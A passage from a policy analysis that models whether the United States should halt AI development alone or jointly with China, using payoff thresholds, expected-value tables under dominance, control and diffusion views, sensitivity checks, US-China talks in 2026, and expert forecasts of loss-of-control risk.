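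There is little sign that a US halt would discourage China even that much. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, writes that Chinese authorities are happy for the United States to slow its own AI development if it is worried, but don't intend to slow down themselves. In his view, the Americans are running sprints while China runs a marathon. This is one columnist's reading of Beijing, but it fits China's emphasis on putting AI to use. China might build AGI later if nobody else was racing to build it, but it would probably still build it, which keeps k close to 1 over the long run.

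### Why a mutual halt is different

If both countries stop, the danger no longer cancels. Suppose nobody building AGI counts as 0, winning is worth W, losing control is worth D, a negative number, and p is the chance of losing control. (W now measures the gain over a world without AGI, rather than over a safe loss.) A country that builds while its rival has stopped can expect (1 − p)W + pD. That is worse than stopping too if

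p > W/(W + |D|)

The race is a stag hunt when p is above this threshold, which is 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Many of the experts' estimates are at or above 10%, so someone who accepts them and thinks losing control is at least nine times as bad as winning is good should want to stop if China does.

The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because nobody loses in a mutual halt. But a country that prefers winning to losing is always worse off if it stops while its rival keeps building. A person can therefore support a mutual halt and oppose a one-sided one without changing their values or probability estimates.

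The argument is strongest for governments that would be content with a world without AGI. A leader who expects AI to cure cancer and slow aging would give W a high value, which raises the threshold. If W were half as large as |D|, p would have to be above 33%. Both governments would also have to believe p is above their own threshold, and they would need a way to stop other countries.

A mutual pause that lets both countries finish slowly and safely is a different agreement, because one of them still wins. In the table of thresholds above, two level countries would pause together if C were above 1.6, compared with 8.9 for pausing alone. When one country is ahead by 0.2, it would always join a pause, but the country behind would join only if C were above 3.6, because it would probably come second. So a mutual pause that preserved the American lead would require China to be more worried about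 losing control than the United States had to be. If Rapley is right that Beijing sees runaway AI as mainly an American problem, the two countries' fears are the reverse of what such a deal would require.

Between C = 1.4 and C = 3.6, the leading country does better by pausing, even though its rival will keep racing. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". An American government in this position could reasonably slow down without waiting for Beijing to do the same, as long as it stayed in the race.

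The United States could promise China a share of the winnings. With the numbers used for the suicide region, Tan's formula implies that the follower would need about 44% of the value before the rush to deploy disappeared entirely. No American president has offered anything like that, and China would have to trust a winner with overwhelming power to keep its promise. Smaller guarantees, such as equal access to new medicines, would still reduce the incentive to come first.

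*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds sabotage to the countries' choices. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but in the basic version each country does best by sabotaging the other. The rivalry becomes more dangerous if "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes are possible, but risks that build up over time and threaten both countries could make them willing to cooperate. Tan finds that shared danger has no effect only because he assumes that the rival will go ahead, whereas in Root's model both countries could still stop, so the danger gives them a reason to do so.

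### How sure each side has to be

Even in a stag hunt, a government won't stop if it thinks the other side will cheat. The payoffs show how much confidence it needs. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, stopping pays when the chance that the rival really stops is at least

(1 − p)W/(p|D|)

| Chance of losing control (p) | If it is 9 times as bad as winning is good | If it is 99 times as bad |
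|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never enough | 19% |
| 10% | 100% | 9% |
| 20% | 44% | 4% |
| 50% | 11% | 1% |

If a country thinks losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, then at a p of exactly 10% it would have to be certain that its rival would stop too. At 20%, it could accept slightly worse than even odds that the rival would stop. Fear of AI can therefore partly make up for a lack of trust. However, the table treats an agreement as a single decision, and a government that could catch cheating early and restart would need less confidence.

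Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two countries need ways to share information and verify each other's commitments. In every version of their game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, and it can't punish cheating it doesn't detect. Inspectors could monitor chips and large data centers, or independent auditors could test the models. These methods are still immature, and a ban on large training runs would be easier to check than a promise to take more care.

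Good monitoring can also create danger near the end of a race. Tan explains that as long as neither country is close to AGI, reliable monitoring lets the leader ignore its rival and concentrate on safety. But if the follower learns that the leader is about to deploy, it might rush out an unsafe system of its own. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams also take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. So monitoring works best with an agreement that limits what both countries may build, and without those limits it could make a close race more dangerous.

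A one-sided halt would not require verifying Chinese compliance, since China hasn't promised anything. The United States would still have to watch Chinese progress to know when to restart, and without an agreement it would have no right to inspect anything.

### US-China talks in late 2026

Washington and Beijing were talking about AI by late 2026, but not about stopping. Their officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva talks did not continue under the next American administration. According to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, after two years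 without official talks.

At the White House in September, the United States and China agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but it was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other. The two governments also used different names for the dialogue. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

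In November, Bessent said the US and Chinese governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue came with no commitment to slow development.

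Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

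These agreements could still help. Shared testing methods would make a Chinese-built AI safer for Americans, whether or not the United States stays in the race, and an incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. But neither government has agreed to limit its training runs or let the other inspect its data centers. A president who halted American development now would have no assurance that China would follow. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs among the main unresolved issues.

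## The estimate run on three sets of assumptions

How much the United States would lose or gain by halting alone depends on uncertain inputs. People who argue about the race tend to make one of three sets of assumptions about them. Those with a "dominance view" think a lead in transformative AI will probably be decisive and that Chinese developers would be careless. Those with a "control view" think the main danger is losing control of AI and that racing makes it much worse. Those with a "diffusion view" expect AI to spread between countries as earlier technologies did, so that no lead lasts.

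The numbers below illustrate these positions. They are not anyone's published estimates.

| | Dominance | Control | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a Chinese lead is decisive (d) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Value of a decisive Chinese lead (b_D) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Value of an indecisive Chinese lead (b_N) | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Chance that the US leads if it stays in (q) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
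| Chance of loss of control if it stays in (r_S) | 5% | 40% | 3% |
| Chance of loss of control if it cedes (r_C) | 10% | 20% | 3% |
| Average value of a Chinese lead (b) | 0.42 | 0.785 | 0.937 |
| Value of staying in | 0.895 | 0.561 | 0.958 |
| Value of ceding | 0.378 | 0.628 | 0.908 |
| **Cost of ceding** | **0.52** | **−0.07** | **0.05** |

Americans gain by ceding only under the control view, and only if r_C is below about 28.5%. Ceding would therefore have to lower the 40% risk by more than about 11.5 percentage points.

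### Replacing the weakest assumptions

Each view includes inputs that look extreme compared with the evidence. The dominance view sets d at 0.6, but the estimate weighted most heavily toward Pimpale's warnings about nuclear deterrence was 0.39. Its b_D of 0.1 is well below the 0.42 for someone who expects lock-in. It also assumes that ceding doubles the risk of losing control, but even the least favorable case raised that risk by only about half.

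The control view has the opposite problem, because it assumes that ceding halves the risk, which happens only in the most favorable case. The middle case's 14% cut would lower the risk from 40% to 34%. The diffusion view's 3% risk is below the medians of 5% and 10% in the survey by Grace and colleagues, and its b_D is low for people who mostly expect China to have limited aims.

| View | Inputs replaced | Original cost | New cost |
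|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | d = 0.39, b_D = 0.42, r_C = 7.4% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Control | b_D = 0.66, r_C = 34% | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Diffusion | b_D = 0.79, r_S = 5%, r_C = 4.3% | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The replacement values halve the dominance view's loss and eliminate the control view's gain. Changing r_C alone would turn that gain of 0.07 into a loss of 0.05, and the higher b_D then reduces the loss to 0.01. The replacements are also judgments, but they rest on more evidence than the originals.

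### Which inputs change the answer

The next table uses the original numbers and varies one input at a time from the low to the high end of a plausible range. When r_S changes, r_C changes in proportion.

| Input and range | Dominance | Control | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| d, from 0.05 to 0.6 | 0.16 to 0.52 | −0.15 to 0.04 | 0.05 to 0.34 |
| b_D, from 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.52 to 0.18 | −0.01 to −0.14 | 0.06 to 0.03 |
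| b_N, from 0.9 to 1 | 0.52 to 0.48 | −0.05 to −0.09 | 0.10 to 0.03 |
| q, from 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.35 to 0.52 | −0.08 to −0.04 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| r_S, from 5% to 40% | 0.52 to 0.48 | 0.12 to −0.07 | 0.05 to 0.03 |
| r_C, from half of r_S to 1.5 times r_S | 0.49 to 0.51 | −0.07 to 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.06 |

Under the control view, ceding becomes a loss if d is above 0.5, if r_C is above 28.5%, or if r_S is below 33% while r_C stays at 20%. The other inputs change only the size of the result, as do all the inputs under the other views.

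Varying q, the chance that America leads, never changes the sign of the estimate. Under the control view, ceding would still be slightly better even if the United States were certain to lead. The estimate depends far more on how ceding affects the risk of losing control than on q.

The result under the diffusion view is less secure than the table suggests. If AI spreads easily, Americans lose little by coming second, so a modest gain in safety is enough to justify ceding. Someone who otherwise holds this view, but puts r_S at 10% and expects ceding to halve it, should be indifferent between the two policies. The result under the dominance view is much harder to overturn. With r_C at 10%, r_S would have to be about 60% before ceding became the better policy.

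A small change in one payoff also changes the result in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). The paper starts with a table of payoffs in which a country does best by racing, whatever its rival does. It then lowers the payoff from 4 to 3 for a country that races while its rival holds back, because a lead might not be decisive. A payoff of 3 is no better than what the country gets when neither races, so racing is no longer always the best choice.

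Raising b_D makes ceding look better, because Americans have less to fear from a Chinese lead. But Aarne and Petrie observe that it can also make breaking an agreement more tempting, especially when the risk of catastrophe is low, because a country that races and loses has less to fear too.

### Adding war

In the earlier illustration, the damage-weighted risk of war was 2.5% if the United States stays in the race and 1.9% if it cedes. With those figures, the cost of ceding is 0.50 under the dominance view, −0.07 under the control view and 0.04 under the diffusion view, so including the risk of war hardly changes the results.

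A larger difference in war risk could change these results. Under the diffusion view, ceding is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of war by about five percentage points, but people with that view have little reason to expect such a reduction, because neither country would gain much by attacking to prevent a lead that won't last. Under the control view, the gain from ceding disappears if w_C rises to 13%, as it might if Beijing saw a chance to take Taiwan. Under the dominance view, w_S would have to be nearly 60% to justify ceding.

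Strategists take the possibility of war over Taiwan seriously. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 450 experts, and the futures it describes include a conflict there that threatens to become a world war. Such forecasts help estimate the general level of danger, but the loss from ceding depends on the difference between w_S and w_C.

### Inputs that rise together

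The dominance view combines very powerful AI with a low risk of losing control of it, although the two would probably rise together.

Forecasters also expect the danger to grow with AI's power. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly.

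Under the dominance view, using the control view's risks, an r_S of 40% and an r_C of 20%, would reduce the loss from ceding from 0.52 to 0.23. The connection also works in the other direction, because an AI that could escape everyone's control would probably be powerful enough to make a lead decisive if people did control it. Under the control view, setting d to 0.6 would turn the gain of 0.07 from ceding into a loss of 0.04. Linking the inputs therefore weakens both the strongest case for ceding and the strongest case against it.

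The link also makes it easy to count the risk of losing control twice. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a decisive advantage is less likely than people assume, because the leader has to stay in control of its AI and very fast progress makes that harder. This is a good reason to doubt that any country will dominate, but lowering d for this reason would count the risk again, because d is the chance of a decisive lead *if people keep control*.

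Rapid progress might also make an American-led outcome worse. The same panel's median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. If all eight faced equal and independent risks, each would have about a 12% chance, near the bottom of the earlier 10 to 30% range for autocracy under an American lead. This is only a rough check, because the risks are surely neither equal nor independent.

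### Spending part of the lead instead

A slowdown fits into the same equation. The United States remains in the race with a slightly lower chance of leading (q_P) and a lower chance of loss of control (r_P):

Value of slowing = (1 − r_P)(q_P + (1 − q_P)b)

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* can be used to estimate the safety gained per month. It models three labs during a "takeoff" that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule serving their joint interests would extend the takeoff to 69 months and cut that chance to about 4%.

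The model adds up each month's risk to get a cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. At the racing pace, one more month of delay lowers H by 0.083, or 6%. Three months would lower it by about 17%, which would reduce a 40% risk to 35%.

Suppose, for illustration, that American companies slow down by three months and that this costs ten percentage points of q:

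| Value of each policy | Dominance | Control | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in | 0.895 | 0.561 | 0.958 |
| Three-month slowdown | 0.847 | 0.598 | 0.956 |
| Ceding | 0.378 | 0.628 | 0.908 |

The slowdown is a modest loss under the dominance view, a gain under the control view and almost neutral under the diffusion view. It also needs a much smaller reduction in risk than ceding does to be worthwhile. Under the control view, the threshold is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 11.5 for ceding. Under the dominance view, the slowdown would be a loss even if it removed the whole 5% risk.

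These figures may make the slowdown look better than it is, because they are based on the assumption that it makes AI safer no matter who builds it. If it made only American AI safer, the gain under the control view would be 0.02 instead of 0.04. The model's safety estimate also depends on scenario inputs that nobody has measured, including the 75%.

A slowdown by one company would achieve much less, because its rivals would only partly match it. Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, and in the model it doesn't slow the race.

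In the 75% scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of the takeoff, which is a reason to slow down late. But Gan warns in *Agreements Have a Clock* that domestic rules that slow development late can raise global risk, because the follower can catch up when AI is already very capable. A lead also shrinks during a mutual pause. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up when the pause starts but less than six after two years, because the supply of computing power keeps growing.

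A verified slowdown with China would be worth more. Rodriguez and Cox describe one such proposal, called Plan A, whose designers give something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening. One of the designers expects roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Under the control view, reducing r_S from 40% to 15% without changing q would be worth 0.23. A 5 to 20% chance of such a deal is therefore worth 0.01 to 0.05, and the United States could pursue it without leaving the race.

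### What forecasters can supply

Better inputs would have to come mostly from expert elicitation, a structured way of asking informed people for probabilities. In a good elicitation, experts give a range as well as a best guess for a precisely defined outcome, and they assess each policy separately. The most important step would be to ask for r_S and r_C side by side, because the difference between them determines the sign of the estimate under the control view.

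The available surveys give very different figures for the general danger. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports in full the survey of practitioners that Mauro summarized. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The survey recruited respondents through professional networks, so it may overrepresent people already interested in AI risk.

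AI operating outside human control also isn't necessarily disastrous. Only one in four respondents put the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more. So 33% is too high for r_S unless most cases of AI operating outside human control would be disastrous. The Forecasting Research Institute's 10% is probably too low, because it covers only mass death.

The choice between these surveys would change the answer. Under the control view, if ceding halves r_S, then ceding gains 0.03 when r_S is 33% but loses 0.10 when r_S is 10%.

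Experts are also divided on how widely frontier AI will spread, which affects d. For the CFR survey *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal asked respondents to place the world of 2035 on a scale from a few frontier developers to dozens. The answers clustered toward both ends, and only 10% were near the middle. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected a few developers to dominate, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or older. The average answer would describe a future that few respondents expect, but using an average for d would still give the right expected cost if d were the equation's only uncertain input.

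Forecasts of timing affect q. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2039 if it came at all, which together give only a 20% chance by 2039. With the earlier illustrative chances of an American lead, q would be at most 0.5. The AI Futures Project's much earlier dates imply a much higher q.

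### How good such forecasts have been

Forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) answered questions about threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions that have resolved. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field had given them 24.6%. In spring 2026, experts in the newer panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported a model at 3.1 hours. This is a reason to give less weight to the panel's late date for AGI.

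In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions showed no relationship to their beliefs about existential risk, so a good record doesn't yet show whose r_S to trust. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy substantially. But individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, which is worrying when they are forecasting a technology that might cause very large changes.

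Long-range forecasts about war and power have a mixed record. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examines forecasts of up to 25 years made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes in national borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where expertise didn't help. The risk of war over Taiwan may be one of those subjects.

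### Running the whole range

An analyst could also run a Monte Carlo analysis, as Sytsma did with his models, by computing the equation thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs. The input ranges should reflect both each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that each accounts for about half of the variation in forecasts, so using only the experts' best guesses would make the ranges much too narrow.

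A small grid can illustrate the method. Let q be 0.78, and give three other inputs the low, middle and high values suggested by the evidence so far:

- The average value of a Chinese lead (b) is 0.74, 0.89 or 0.92.
- The risk of losing control if the United States stays in (r_S) is 5%, 20% or 50%.
- Ceding cuts that risk by about half, cuts it by 14%, or raises it by about half.

There are 27 combinations. If each middle value gets half the weight and each extreme gets a quarter, the average loss from ceding is 0.07. Individual results range from a gain of 0.21 to a loss of 0.28, and ceding has a 25% probability of being the better policy.

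The grid treats the inputs as independent. If the worst value of b always came with the highest r_S, and the best with the lowest, the average loss from ceding would be 0.06 and the chance that ceding is better would fall to 19%. Sytsma also drew his inputs independently, and linking them would probably change his percentages.

These probabilities come from the weights, not from past cases. Anyone who thinks ceding is as likely to halve the risk as to leave it nearly unchanged would get a much higher chance that the United States gains by ceding.

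### What is worth learning first

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning something before choosing. In the grid, staying in the race is the better choice on average, so information has value only if it could change that choice.

Learning only r_S is worth nothing, because staying in the race remains better on average even when r_S is 50%. Learning how ceding would change the risk is worth 0.005, and learning both is worth 0.011. Perfect knowledge of all three inputs is worth only 0.015. So the most useful research would find out how Chinese developers would behave if they led, and how well they could control their systems. Another survey of the general danger would help much less.

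A disaster caused by AI might give governments some information. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurs, would come by 2031. That makes about a 16% chance of such a warning by 2031, so a government that waits for one may wait too long.

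Governments can also decide in advance how to respond to what they learn. IFP proposes an "if-then" form of pacing, in which officials identify the kinds of automated AI research that could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff into safety work or into applications of existing models. Sytsma recommends tracking how fast a leader deploys AI, invests in hardware and learns from deployment. Those measurements would help the United States tell whether a lead was becoming decisive while there was still time to respond.

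### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Under deep uncertainty, people can't agree on the probabilities or even on the right model. They can still look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever view is right. One method compares policies by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one available if a given view is right.

| Policy | Regret: dominance | Regret: control | Regret: diffusion | Largest regret |
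|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Three-month slowdown | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Ceding | 0.52 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

Ceding has by far the largest possible regret, and the slowdown has the smallest. But the slowdown's advantage over staying in the race is small, and it disappears if the three-month delay lowers q by more than about 13 percentage points. This method gives an extreme view as much influence as a reasonable one, so analysts should choose the views carefully.

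Anyone who publishes such an estimate should list every input with its source and say which inputs are guesses. The range of results and the break-even values are more useful than the average, because a reader who disagrees about r_C can use them to see whether the disagreement matters. Two decimal places are enough to check the arithmetic, but the evidence supports far less precision.
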